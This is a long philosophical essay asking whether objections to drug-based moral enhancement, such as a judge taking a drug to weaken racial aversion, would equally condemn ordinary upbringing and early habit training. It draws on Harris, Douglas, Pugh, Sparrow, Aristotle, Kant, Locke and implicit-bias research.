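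Rewards also teach a child that sharing brings praise. But that is a belief about what adults will do, and Harris wants people to be good on the basis of evidence and argument about what is best. A child who had learned only when to expect praise would stop sharing once the adults left the room. Parents hope she will keep sharing, and if praise helps to bring that about, perhaps by making sharing pleasant in itself, it does so by changing what she likes.

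So the premise is true of some of what good parents do, which is all Douglas needs. The best reply is that rewards and reprimands are acceptable only when they accompany explanation or prepare a child for it. Whether early habit training needs that kind of justification is a separate question, but James could meet the condition by going through the figures with his colleague in the same week that he takes his drug.

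### Does prejudice rest on false beliefs?

Harris could accept everything so far and still doubt that direct methods would work on racial aversion. Praise may stop a toddler from grabbing, but Harris says that prejudice "usually has cognitive content and often makes factual claims", so he calls rationality and education the most obvious countermeasure.

Douglas points out that this conclusion is limited, since the most obvious remedy need not be the only effective one. To raise a problem for James, Harris would have to show that only methods that improve cognition can reduce racial aversion. Douglas thinks Harris cannot show this from either the content of the aversion or its causes.

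Douglas agrees that racial aversion involves some beliefs. If Ann feels averse to Bob because of his race, she must at least tacitly believe that Bob belongs to that race. But this belief may be true. Harris's argument requires false, stereotypic beliefs, such as the belief that people of Bob's race are dangerous, and Douglas argues that aversion can exist without them.

Douglas's evidence comes from research on implicit bias, which psychologists usually measure with a computer task that records how quickly people pair faces of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words. He reports that this bias is uncorrelated with stereotypic beliefs, that the two motivate different behaviour, and that they seem to involve different brain systems. The bias is associated with activity in the amygdala, a region also involved in fear.

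In their influential paper *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, Amodio and Devine (2006) gave white American students one task that measured negative feeling towards black people and another that measured how strongly they stereotyped black people as athletic but unintelligent. Scores on the two tasks did not correlate. Students with more negative feeling sat further away from a black partner's belongings, and those with stronger stereotypes expected the partner to do worse on academic questions than on questions about sport.

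Later work suggests that feelings and stereotypes are less separate than this. Kurdi and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Implicit Intergroup Attitudes and Beliefs*, gave 1,942 people tasks that measured both for the same social groups. The average correlation was 0.31, which contradicts Douglas's claim that the two are uncorrelated, although each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. In another experiment, pairing groups with pleasant or unpleasant material changed people's feelings about those groups, and people's stereotypes shifted in the same direction. This is also a problem for Harris, because the beliefs seem to have followed the feelings. If prejudice sometimes develops in that order, weakening the aversion might improve the beliefs.

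Douglas has another argument that doesn't depend on these measurements. Even if false beliefs caused James's aversion, he might be able to weaken it without correcting them. Painkillers reduce pain without treating the injury, and antidepressants can lift a patient's mood, though they probably don't remove the cause of the depression. Even if a false belief is part of the aversion itself, a drug might act on another part, such as the bodily arousal James feels when a black defendant enters the courtroom. This argument seems right, but it shows only that such a method is possible, and someone still has to find one that works.

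The methods that psychologists have tried have had discouraging results. Lai and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 participants. One was a vivid story in which a black man rescues the reader from a white attacker. Another repeatedly paired black faces with positive words. All nine reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

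Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed these data in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*. The participants came from 18 university campuses, and the average score on each campus returned to roughly where it had started. Individual students' scores moved around largely at random rather than returning to their own earlier levels. Vuletich and Payne suggest that the measure reflects a person's surroundings more than a lasting trait. If so, it may be a poor guide to an aversion like James's, which he has had since childhood.

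Forscher and colleagues (2019) covered far more research in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies concerned implicit measures in general, not only racial ones. Many procedures changed people's scores, usually by less than 0.3 of a standard deviation. Effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them. Procedures that induced a mood or emotion were among the least effective at changing scores.

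These results seriously weaken any argument that a treatment would reduce prejudice because it reduces implicit bias. If a drug company showed only that its product lowered scores on such a task, James would have little reason to expect fairer sentencing. The results do less damage to Douglas's claim about what is possible, because the studies mostly tested brief exercises, and a judge could take a short-acting drug every day he sat in court. They also do not favour Harris's remedy over direct methods, since a failure to change behaviour through these tasks does not show that education would succeed.

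Evidence about ordinary contact between groups is more encouraging. People who get to know members of another group tend to become less prejudiced against it. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How Does Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?*, combined earlier studies to compare three possible explanations. Contact increased knowledge of the other group, as Harris would predict, but this explained less of the drop in prejudice than reduced anxiety and greater empathy did. Many of the studies were correlational, so they cannot show which change came first. Still, seating children of different backgrounds together at school may reduce prejudice more by making them comfortable with one another than by teaching them facts about each other's groups.

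### Emotions in a network

Even a drug that reliably weakened one emotion might leave a person morally little better. Carman (2021), in *The limits of direct modulation of emotion for moral enhancement*, assumes that moral enhancement is permissible but argues that Douglas's method is likely to be ineffective. In her view, an emotion belongs to a network of other dispositions and responses, and the person's cares and goals underlie this network. Beliefs and other thoughts also affect how the person sees a situation. If these don't change, they will keep producing bad motives after the drug has weakened the targeted emotion.

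Even if James felt no aversion, he might still want to please colleagues who admire severity, care less about what happens to families in one part of town, and notice the details in a file that fit his old expectations. Douglas's reply to Harris therefore does not answer Carman's objection, because an emotion can be free of false beliefs and still be connected to desires, concerns and habits of attention like these.

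Carman's objection is mostly about how narrow a method is, so it also applies to non-biomedical methods, which can be narrow just as drugs can. The philanderer who stays away from the bar may still care more about being desired than about keeping his word. If so, he will find an opportunity at work or on his phone. Giving James accurate figures could fail for the same reason, since a judge who cares little about a group of people can learn the truth about them without treating them better.

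Systematic desensitisation is narrow as well, but a fear of spiders has few connections with the rest of a person's life, so removing it usually achieves what the patient wanted. Racial aversion, like infidelity, probably has more of these connections. Carman's objection applies least to a child's upbringing, because parents spend years on it and affect what the child cares about as well as how she reacts. No pill does that on its own, but neither does a single reprimand or sticker chart, and James could combine a drug with other changes to his life.

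Carman's conclusion is also compatible with Douglas's definition of moral enhancement, which a partial improvement can satisfy. If James loses one source of bias and keeps three, the defendants before him may be better off. That would fall short of what Carman calls robust and meaningful moral change, and of what Persson and Savulescu want, but it might still make the drug worth taking.

A more radical version of the objection is that no one can change an emotion without also changing thought. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) argue in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* that moral and cognitive capacities are too intertwined to enhance separately. They draw on the philosopher Peter Hacker, who holds that an emotion depends on what a person knows or believes. To fear someone is partly to believe that he is a threat. If this is correct, a drug could not remove James's fear of a defendant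 without also removing his belief that the defendant is a threat.

People who are afraid of flying are a problem for this view, since they often say the plane is safe and board it with their families. Hacker can reply that part of them believes otherwise. Even if he is right and the belief goes with the fear, Douglas's category would still apply, because it concerns how the change is made. A drug that removed a false belief by calming James would not have improved his reasoning or given him any evidence.

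Pavarini and colleagues do show that everyday practices often affect thought and feeling together. They cite experiments in which people short of sleep cheated more on a trivia test and showed more negative implicit attitudes towards social groups. In another experiment, people who had practised focusing and calming their minds, without any moral instruction, were more likely to give up a seat to a stranger in pain. A judge who goes to bed early before a trial may therefore be fairer the next morning, partly because he thinks more clearly and partly because he is less irritable. Harris would presumably approve of the clearer thinking, but it would be odd to object to the early night until the judge knew which of the two changes had helped.

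## If altering emotions takes away freedom, does a good upbringing do so too?

Suppose James's drug works, and after a few months he feels no aversion to black defendants. Harris would still worry that James had given up freedom, which Harris calls "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life" in a passage that Douglas quotes. The freedom he has in mind includes the freedom to behave badly.

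A good upbringing seems to take away the same freedom. At eighteen, a girl who has been raised well does not consider torturing the neighbour's dog, and the suggestion would sicken her. Her parents began to form this reaction long before she could have agreed to it. If a drug with the same effect would take away a precious freedom, it is hard to see why fifteen years of upbringing did not.

### Doing wrong and choosing to do wrong

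Harris never precisely defines the "freedom to fall". In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, Pugh finds that Harris uses the phrase for two different freedoms. One is freedom of action, the freedom to carry out an immoral act, which Harris has in mind when he criticises Douglas for accepting "making the unacceptable undoable". The other is freedom of choice, the freedom to decide what to do, as when Harris writes of "the exhilaration and joy of choosing".

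Pugh illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes a form of aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he starts to form the intention to hurt someone, he feels too sick to go through with it. The prison chaplain complains that Alex can no longer choose, and many readers have agreed. Pugh, following John McMillan, thinks the chaplain is factually mistaken. Alex still wants to hurt people and still sets out to do it, but nausea stops him, so he has lost freedom of action.

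Pugh then imagines a revised Ludovico technique, which changes Alex's emotions so that he never decides to attack anyone. This Alex does not feel sick, because he never forms the intention to attack, and he has lost freedom of choice. The original technique leaves Alex's motives just as bad, so it counts as moral enhancement only if better conduct is enough.

The revised Alex resembles a well-brought-up person much more than the original does. Parents who rely on fear may produce a boy who would love to hit his sister but doesn't dare. Most parents hope for a boy who doesn't want to hurt her, and the better they succeed, the more they have changed what he is likely to choose. An objector therefore can't exempt upbringing by arguing that only freedom of choice matters, because that is the freedom upbringing affects most.

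Harris's readers disagree about which freedom he means. Pugh says that Persson and Savulescu read Harris as worried that enhancement would make immoral acts impossible, while the philosopher David DeGrazia reads him as worried that it would threaten the freedom to choose them. In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (2017), Diéguez and Véliz also read him as concerned with choice, because a drug puts no external obstacle in anyone's way.

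Pugh more charitably suggests that Harris thinks the two freedoms are hard to separate. If Alex can't bring himself to decide on violence, then in practice he can't commit it either, even though nobody would stop him. People also consider what they believe they can do when they choose, so someone with very few options may stop wanting the others. "Agents are quintessentially actors", Harris writes, and he thinks that decisions are worth little if they cannot lead to anything.

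Harris has also softened the objection. Diéguez and Véliz point out that he later denied claiming that enhancement would remove freedom entirely, and claimed only that it would remove "some significant measure" of it. He also accepted that some forms of enhancement would leave room for freedom. By then his main objection was that altering attitudes bypasses reasoning. That objection is about how people acquire their motives, so it could apply even to someone who had every option open to her.

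### A child for whom cruelty is unthinkable

Persson and Savulescu argue that children consent neither to moral education nor to biomedical enhancement, and that both shape what they will later want. A three-year-old cannot refuse to learn that hitting is wrong, and her upbringing will help form any opinion she later has of it. If either fact were enough to make an intervention wrong, raising a child would be wrong too.

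This comparison answers two complaints about giving such drugs to children, but not others. Savulescu has been more cautious about other ways of altering children's brains. The Oxford Martin School's *What are the ethics of using brain stimulation technologies for ‘enhancement’* quotes a 2014 article he wrote with Hannah Maslen and others. They argue that as brain stimulation moves from treating a disorder towards enhancement, its benefits and risks become harder to weigh, and "the need to protect the child's (future) autonomy looms larger". Parents who use praise and reprimands can see how their daughter responds and change their approach. They might not be able to do so with a treatment that permanently altered her brain.

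Persson and Savulescu think that a woman who finds cruelty unthinkable hasn't lost anything. They expect morally enhanced people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. Wrongdoing would be "impossible" for enhanced people only in the sense that it already is for an ordinary virtuous person, who is physically able to do wrong but cannot find the motivation.

They also argue more generally that enhancement cannot reduce freedom. If people can be free even when prior causes fix everything they do, enhancement would only make those causes lead more often to what people judge to be good. If people are free only when nothing fully determines their choices, enhancement could never be fully effective, because their freedom would limit it. The same argument would apply to moral education.

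This argument is too hasty, though. Philosophers who believe that freedom is compatible with prior causes usually care a great deal about which causes produce an action, and many would deny that a person under hypnosis acts freely. And if freedom requires open possibilities, a treatment might close some of them without closing all. The argument does show that making good conduct more dependable need not make people less free.

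Diéguez and Véliz conclude that a virtuous person is no less free than an evildoer. Aristotle thought that such a person does the right thing without inner conflict, because bad options do not tempt her. Her principles and values limit what she will consider, but she also uses them to make decisions. Without those principles and values, she would have more options but less idea how to choose between them.

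They also point to the long decline in homicide in Europe, which they attribute to better schooling, higher living standards, legal reform and other changes. They think it would be preposterous to claim that Europeans are less free because fewer of them kill. That seems right, though most Europeans may be as able to commit murder as their ancestors were. The example shows that making wrongdoing rarer need not reduce freedom, but it doesn't settle whether someone who is unable to do wrong is less free.

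Harris's objection is about freedom, so he does not want to say that the woman has lost the chance to earn credit by overcoming temptation. When Persson and Savulescu took him to be talking about whether people deserve praise, he replied, in a passage that Pugh quotes, "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." But it is then difficult to identify what freedom she lacks, since she can choose her work, her friends and whom to help. Diéguez and Véliz add that a more sensitive person may notice options that a callous one overlooks, such as several ways to comfort a grieving colleague.

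Losing the ability to hurt anyone for any reason would be different. After the treatment, Alex cannot fight back when his old victims attack him. A woman who would never hurt a dog for fun could still hit one that was mauling a child. Her upbringing has ruled out cruelty but not force, and she can tell the difference. If her parents had left her too squeamish to defend anybody, they would have taken away a freedom she might badly need.

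Parents can also make things unthinkable that are not wrong. A man who cannot imagine marrying outside his parents' religion may have lost a valuable freedom. So it is reasonable to worry about which options parents close, though the option of torturing animals for amusement doesn't seem worth keeping open.

### Douglas's two replies

Douglas first denies that directly altering an emotion must reduce freedom. Giving a person a powerful new desire to donate to charity may restrict him, because it imposes a brute desire on his true self. But another intervention might weaken some of the biases that distort his reasoning, or reduce his temptation to act against his sincere judgement. Douglas thinks this would increase his freedom to be moral, and cannot see how it would decrease his freedom to be immoral.

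James's drug belongs with the second intervention, since it weakens an aversion that keeps him from being as fair as he wants to be. The reply would work less well for a judge who was proud of his racism. He would not see the aversion as an obstacle, and he could complain that the drug had changed his values.

Diéguez and Véliz cite an experiment to support a similar claim. Researchers applied a weak electric current to the front of the brain in 60 Dutch students and found that it reduced their implicit bias towards Moroccan names. Diéguez and Véliz interpret this as better control over unwanted reactions, which the students gained without hearing any argument. But a short-lived change on an implicit measure in such a small sample is weak evidence that anyone became freer. The case of James supports the claim better, even though he is imaginary.

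Parents use both kinds of intervention. A father who teaches his son to count to ten when he is angry gives him more control over what he does. A mother who praises her daughter until she loves giving things away has strengthened a desire, much as the charity intervention would. If the daughter is a toddler, she doesn't yet have sincere moral judgements for this desire to support. If implanting a generous desire restricts freedom, good parents restrict their children's freedom every day, and hardly anybody thinks they should stop.

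In his other reply, Douglas accepts that some interventions reduce freedom and asks whether the benefit might be worth it. If I see one man about to murder another, I should stop him, even though this restricts his freedom to do evil. The simplest explanation is that his freedom to commit the murder matters less than preventing it. Douglas concludes that some improvements in motives or conduct will also justify a loss of freedom.

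Harris recognises that these values can conflict and gives liberty priority. DeGrazia, whom Specker and colleagues quote, warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", because moral behaviour matters a great deal however free it is. The murder example shows that freedom of action can be overridden. Whether it shows the same for freedom of choice is less clear, since grabbing a man's arm does not interfere with his thinking. Pugh reports that the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz would accept restraining the murderer but finds threats to freedom of choice deeply problematic. Bublitz's position is clearly appealing for adults. Applied to children, it would make changing a boy's desires worse than holding him back from his sister, but most parents would say that they hold him back only until his desires have changed.

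### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu test these intuitions with an imaginary computer, the God Machine. In the version they restate in their reply to Harris, it monitors every human mind and can alter a mental state within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It prevents only gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, and does not interfere with petty theft or tax evasion. If someone is about to decide to commit a gross wrong, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine, and they don't regard it as a straightforward case of moral enhancement.

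Most people would never set off the machine. A woman who never comes close to deciding to kill anyone still cannot commit murder, because the machine would stop her. Persson and Savulescu argue that she refrains from murder as freely as she would without it. They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a person can be responsible for what she does even if she could not have done otherwise.

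Harris compares her with someone in a room who does not know that the door is locked, and who is plainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that this person is not free to leave, but they think she may still stay freely. If she stays because she is enjoying the conversation, she deliberates exactly as she would if the door were open. If she could easily try the handle but doesn't bother because she wants to stay, it would be strange for her freedom in staying to depend on a lock that she freely chose not to check.

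Harris finds the machine horrific. He objects that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under it, and he compares it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever anyone learns by torturing a child does not justify the child's suffering. They compare the machine to law, which also restricts people without enslaving them, though they admit that the machine goes further because it makes murder impossible rather than just forbidding it.

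Harris thinks the absence of evil is not enough, and asks in *Moral Blindness* whether a real moral enhancement could deny people the possibility of "autonomously choosing to try to be good". This does not quite answer the case of the woman who never sets off the machine, since she chooses to be good without its help. Pugh offers a better answer by reading Harris as concerned with whether a person's choices affect what happens in the world. Under the machine, no murder will happen whatever she decides. Pugh connects this to Aristotle's view that a flourishing life consists in acting virtuously, which takes more than having a virtuous character. If agency of this kind is necessary for flourishing, the machine damages everyone's life, including the lives of people who would never do wrong.

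Pugh doubts that this rescues Harris's argument. The woman might reasonably care whether she is the one who refrains from murder, even if the machine guarantees that nobody will commit murder. Aristotle also thought that flourishing requires friends and other external goods, and murderers take these away. Preventing murder may therefore protect more flourishing than it destroys.

Even if Harris is right about the machine, his best argument does not apply to upbringing. A well-brought-up man can still decide to walk past a stranger who has collapsed in the street, and if he does, the stranger stays on the ground. The same would be true if a drug had made him kinder. Parents and drugs change the person but leave the outcome up to him, whereas the machine would intervene if he chose wrongly. So if the machine is bad because it takes away this freedom, that is no reason to object to James's drug.

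### Motives that a person can call her own

Perhaps freedom depends less on which options a person has than on whether her motives are really her own. In an influential account of this idea, Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict who wants a drug but wishes that this desire did not move her to act. When she takes the drug, she does not act freely, because she acts on a desire she rejects.

Pugh explains that DeGrazia adds a condition about the past. A motive is authentically a person's own if she identifies with it and this identification does not come mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. James easily meets this standard, since he chose his drug in order to be fair.

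A small child cannot reflect carefully, so it makes more sense to ask what she will think when she grows up. A woman of thirty who learns that her parents made her generous by praising her will probably be grateful or amused. If she learned that they had secretly put a drug in her cereal to make her generous, she might feel that they had tampered with her, even if she was glad to be generous. DeGrazia's account can explain this difference without condemning drugs in general. A woman whose parents had told her about the drug, or who didn't mind, could still call her generosity her own.

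But upbringing also shapes what a person finds alienating. A man from a strict sect may reflect as carefully as he can and feel only gratitude for his indoctrination, because he judges it by the values the sect gave him. Some philosophers therefore want a condition that does not depend on what the person would think. Pugh discusses the view that a desire is inauthentic if it arose in a way that bypassed the person's control over her mental life. On this view, brainwashing undermines freedom even if the victim never objects. James would still meet this condition, because he controls what happens to his mind by giving valid consent.

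A toddler does not consent to her early upbringing and has very little control over her mental life. Either her upbringing bypasses what control she has, and the kindness it produces is not authentically hers, or she has too little control for anyone to bypass. Almost everyone would prefer the second answer, but it would apply equally to a drug her parents gave her at the same age, so it does not distinguish upbringing from the drug.

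### Control by another person

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks the real problem is control by other people. As Pugh presents his view, involuntary moral enhancement is wrong because one person engineers another to think and feel in a certain way.

This view offers a good answer to one of Persson and Savulescu's arguments. They believe that women are by nature more altruistic and less aggressive than men on average, and they note that nobody considers women less free. They conclude that making men more like women should not reduce men's freedom either. Hauskeller can agree that women are no less free and still object to altering men, because someone would be deliberately changing the men, whereas nobody designed women's temperaments to control them.

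Robert Sparrow makes a related argument in *Better living through chemistry*. He draws on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could whenever he liked. Sparrow thinks the God Machine would make people unfree in the same way, even if they have always behaved well and it has never interfered with them.

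Hauskeller also draws on an idea from Jürgen Habermas to try to explain why this freedom matters so much. If people could engineer one another's motives, they might stop seeing themselves as free and equal beings who answer to reasons. They would become "means to the end of morality". Since morality depends on people seeing one another as free and equal, Hauskeller has a reason to rank this freedom above even the prevention of serious harm.

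Parents seem to be a problem for his view, because if the wrong is being under someone else's control, a normal childhood seems to involve a great deal of it. Parents decide what their daughter eats, whom she plays with and which stories she hears, and they deliberately try to make her feel guilty about some things and proud of others. Few adults have as much control over another adult's mind.

Habermas's argument about genetic enhancement before birth suggests a reply. Parents can talk with a child and she can answer back, which is impossible with an embryo. For Habermas, people show one another respect through conversation in which each side can make claims and challenge the other's. An upbringing can grow into such a conversation. This account fits the upbringing of a nine-year-old well, but that of a toddler poorly. It also gives no reason to object to a treatment that a doctor offers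 James after a long and honest discussion.

Another reply is that parents may use their power only for certain purposes. Gheaus (2016) argues that children have full moral status, so adults should seek equal relationships with them. Unequal power is acceptable only as far as it is needed to give the child the advantages justice requires, or to instil morally required features. Parents may therefore teach their daughter not to hurt people, but may not mould her simply to suit their own preferences. Gheaus uses this argument to oppose many kinds of parental enhancement.

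This seems a sensible limit on parents, and it would protect most of what good ones do. But it restricts the purposes for which parents may use their power, not the means. If a child needed a drug to develop ordinary concern for others, the principle would seem to allow it, though not if patient discipline would work just as well, since the drug would then be unnecessary. Hauskeller's objection would then still rule out a great deal, such as a government drugging citizens to make them obedient, but it would not show that drugs are worse than discipline.

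### Pugh's dilemma

Pugh argues that anyone who objects to moral enhancement on grounds of freedom has to decide how valuable that freedom is, and that either answer creates a problem for the objection. He limits this argument to interventions without consent, including those accepted under coercion, because the objection is probably strongest there. The argument therefore does not cover James, who takes his drug willingly, but it does apply to upbringing, because children have no say in how they are raised.

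Suppose a government wants to give violent offenders a drug that makes them less aggressive, whether they agree or not. If the freedom at stake is only moderately valuable, preventing assaults may justify overriding it. The critic can then explain why it is acceptable for parents to shape a child's feelings, or for a state to lock up dangerous people. But she can no longer rule out the drug just by showing that it reduces freedom. She has to weigh that loss against the assaults the drug would prevent.

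The critic might answer that this freedom is too precious to override even for that purpose. But then any accepted practice that violates it to the same extent is also intolerable. Pugh's example is calming paint in prison cells, which nobody regards as an attack on human dignity. Upbringing is a harder example for the critic, because it changes people much more than paint could. On the critic's view, parents would intolerably violate a child's freedom whenever they taught her to feel sorry for someone she had hurt.

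Pugh thinks Harris's objection, as usually read, fails because it does not show that the freedom to fall is valuable enough. According to Hauskeller's version and the Aristotelian reading of Harris, this freedom is so valuable that ordinary practices seem to violate it.

A critic could give freedom a value in between, high enough to outweigh small benefits but not large ones. This position is reasonable and probably close to what most people believe. It would forbid a state to drug people who drop litter, but might allow it to drug someone who would otherwise kill. It would also let parents stop their children from becoming cruel, while discouraging them from controlling every taste. But it supports only restraint, so a critic who wanted a complete ban would need another argument.

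The critic could also look for a relevant difference between drugs and environmental influences. Pugh mentions a proposal by Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A seven-year-old can hear her father's reprimand, think it unfair and complain to her grandmother. She cannot perceive a drug acting in her bloodstream, so she cannot respond to it in these ways. This is an advantage of reprimands, but a smaller one for a toddler, who hears the tone of voice but does not know that it is meant to change her.

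Many people would answer more simply that adults have a freedom that small children do not yet have. Parents cannot violate their daughter's freedom to make her own moral choices before she has it, and they are helping her to acquire it. Drugging an adult against his will interferes with a freedom he already has. The critic can then value this freedom very highly without condemning parents, though she would still need a different answer for prisons and the paint.

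If small children do not yet have this freedom, a drug cannot take it from them either, so the critic can no longer use this objection against enhancing them. She could reply that upbringing develops a child's ability to choose, while a drug would merely make the child docile. That would be a strong objection to a drug that did make children docile, but a drug that helped an impulsive boy pause before he hit someone might do as much for his freedom as his father's advice to count to ten.

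## If moral change must come through reasons, is early habit training wrong?

Other critics have developed Harris's later complaint that altering attitudes bypasses reasoning. They think a lesson and a drug could leave someone with exactly the same dispositions and still differ morally, because only the lesson gives her reasons. This explains well why it is better to argue with an adult than to sedate him, but its implications for babies are less clear. When a fourteen-month-old bites, her mother frowns, says "No" and puts her down on the floor. The baby cannot understand any reason for not biting, but few people would conclude that her mother should wait to correct her until she can.

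### A pupil who can answer back

In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow applies Habermas's idea of respect through conversation to moral education, which he says takes place mostly in language. A teacher who tells a boy that lying is wrong is addressing a fellow speaker, or someone who will become one, so she owes him a justification if he asks for it. He might even have the better argument and change her mind. In this respect they are equals, despite the difference in age. Someone who uses a drug to reshape another person's feelings treats that person as an object, and the only standard for judging the drug is whether it works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even when the lesson and the drug have identical effects on the brain.

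Sparrow recognises that infants cannot ask for a justification, but he replies that the educator must still be able to give one. In a note, he grants that Habermas may neglect how much moral education involves "brute conditioning". But he takes Habermas to be describing the underlying logic of education, which would be the same even if real parents often fell short of it.

This reply defends the mother of the baby who bites, since she could justify her frown to anyone who asked, and to her daughter in ten years' time. But a father who gives his small son medication for violent outbursts could justify himself in the same way. When the boy was ten, his father could explain why he had started the medication, listen to his complaints, and stop if the boy had a good case. Parents owe their children a justification whichever method they use.

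Sparrow might answer that medication would work however bad a father's reasons for giving it were. But a father's frown would also work on a baby, whatever his reasons. Once the baby learns to talk, she can ask what she did wrong, whereas a boy who doesn't know what his tablet is for has nothing to ask about. This is a strong reason to tell children about any drug that affects their feelings, but a much weaker reason to withhold a drug that a child knows about and can discuss.

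Sparrow's argument does not apply to James, because Sparrow accepts that people who medicate themselves may increase their autonomy. At worst, he writes, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and within limits people have a right to do this to themselves.

### The courtyard of habit

Long before anyone proposed drugs for moral improvement, Aristotle argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that intellectual virtue grows mainly through teaching, while moral virtue comes from habit. He thought people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, and that argument alone is not enough. *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, by Vigani, quotes a passage in which Aristotle compares a student to soil that must be prepared before seed will grow in it. Habit has to teach the student to enjoy and hate the right things before arguments about them can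 have much effect.

Kant trusted habit less, but he also thought early discipline indispensable. In *On Education* (1803), he gave it the purely negative task of restraining a child's unruliness. He thought children first go to school less to learn anything than to get used to sitting still and doing as they are told, so that they will not act on every whim later. He considered neglect of discipline a greater evil than neglect of instruction, because an adult can make up for missed lessons but not for missed discipline. But horses and dogs can be broken in too, and Kant thought it more important that children "learn to think". He wrote that moral culture must rest on maxims, or principles of action, whose reasonableness the child can see for himself. He admitted that this is difficult with young children.

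The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this difficulty the paradox of moral education in his essay *Reason and Habit* (1974). Peters wanted people to have a morality that they could examine and defend, but he knew that children cannot start there. They have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Writers often leave tradition out of the phrase, but it matters because children absorb the customs of a particular community along with their habits. The puzzle is how training that a child cannot question produces an adult who can question it. This is not a paradox in the logical sense, as Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, which quotes Peters's full wording. Peters thought that philosophers could not solve it alone, because it is ultimately a question about how children develop.

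Harðarson finds one of the best answers in John Locke, who wrote on freedom and the upbringing of children in the 1690s. Locke believed that the most pressing "uneasiness" people feel usually moves them to act, and he used the term to cover pain and every kind of desire. A drunkard may see that drink is destroying his health and his estate, but he misses his companions and his usual cup, so he goes to the tavern. To act on reason, he must be able to put off satisfying the desire while he thinks, and his thinking must then give him a new desire strong enough to compete with his thirst. Locke thought children acquire these abilities by practice, so parents should get a child used to controlling her inclinations and make her sensitive to praise and shame, and true moral principles can come later. He warned that "slavish Discipline makes a slavish Temper" and advised reasoning with children almost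 as soon as they can talk.

James's problem is like that of Locke's drunkard. He can see what fairness requires, but this does not produce a feeling strong enough to overcome his aversion. On Locke's account, his upbringing failed him both by giving him the aversion and by not giving him the means to resist it.

Vigani doesn't believe there is a paradox, because it would arise only if habituation were a mindless drill that ended before reasoning began, and Aristotle did not see it that way. He thought that the part of the soul that feels can respond to reason, and that habituation requires teachers and continues into adulthood. Vigani's example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which parents instil long before a child starts school. A father who asks "What do you say?" offers no argument, but his son has to notice that somebody has done something for him. After many reminders,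 the boy may begin to notice kindness unprompted. Vigani suggests that habits contribute to virtue partly by helping people see situations correctly.

On her account, fewer familiar practices bypass a child's understanding. It also gives critics of drugs a good point, since a drug can't make a child aware that her aunt has given her a present. But it applies much less to the baby who bites, or to Kant's pupils learning to sit still.

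### A drug that clears the way

Critics of moral enhancement by drugs can still defend early training, on the grounds that a baby has very little reasoning to bypass and the training prepares her to reason later. Training that left her unable to question it as an adult would be wrong, however well she behaved. This seems a good principle because it explains what is wrong with indoctrination, and Kant, Locke and Peters all arrived at something like it without considering drugs.

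Some drugs would also meet this standard. In another note, Sparrow grants that drugs reducing rage or irritation might make people more responsive to moral reasons. Carter (2017), in *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, argues that even a follower of Kant could accept a drug that weakened counter-moral emotions, because these emotions obstruct moral reasoning. She also points out that Kant later recommended visiting places where the poor live, to arouse sympathy and learn to use it well. Kant therefore accepted people working on their own feelings, at least by ordinary means.

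*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example. A person with ADHD who is prone to violent outbursts takes methylphenidate (Ritalin) and finds that he reacts less quickly and can consider the consequences. The drug has given him the pause that Locke wanted children to learn. If parents may train a boy to pause when he is too young to understand why he should, then giving him the same pause with a drug cannot be wrong merely because he did not reason his way to it. It may still be wrong because of side effects, or because patient training would have worked.

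Sparrow is inclined to think that when someone does the right thing because he has taken a drug of this kind, it is less appropriate to say that he acted for the right reasons. But a judge who needs glasses to read a case file still decides for the reasons in it. James's drug would compete with those reasons if it made him lenient whatever the file contained. If it only stops the aversion from influencing him, the contents of the file have more effect on what he does.

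Sparrow's main test is more useful. Someone acts for the right reasons only if she would have acted differently had the reasons been different. When we praise a woman for helping a man in need, we assume that she would not have been moved in the same way if he had not needed help. Few drugs could make a person's feelings this sensitive to reasons. Whisky, for example, may give someone the courage to do the right thing, but it also makes people braver when they are doing wrong.

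This is a serious problem for drugs that would add a feeling, such as a general warmth towards other people. It is a much smaller problem for James's drug, which weakens an aversion he feels whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Without that aversion, he will respond better to the evidence. Early habits don't pass Sparrow's test very well either. A toddler who has learned that sharing earns praise may offer a peanut to a baby who could choke on it. Her parents expect her to understand later when sharing is a bad idea. An adult whom a drug had made warmer could correct her feelings in the same way, as long as the drug left her judgement intact.

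The critic may reply that James, unlike a child, is already inside Peters's palace and should use the reason he has. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques aimed at attitudes make even a willing person a "passive recipient", a phrase from Schaefer's *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015). It contrasts them with cognitive therapy and "education at advanced ages", which usually demand effort and involvement. This comparison leaves out the training of small children, perhaps rightly, since a method that suits a two-year-old may insult an adult, as stickers for honesty would insult a manager's staff.

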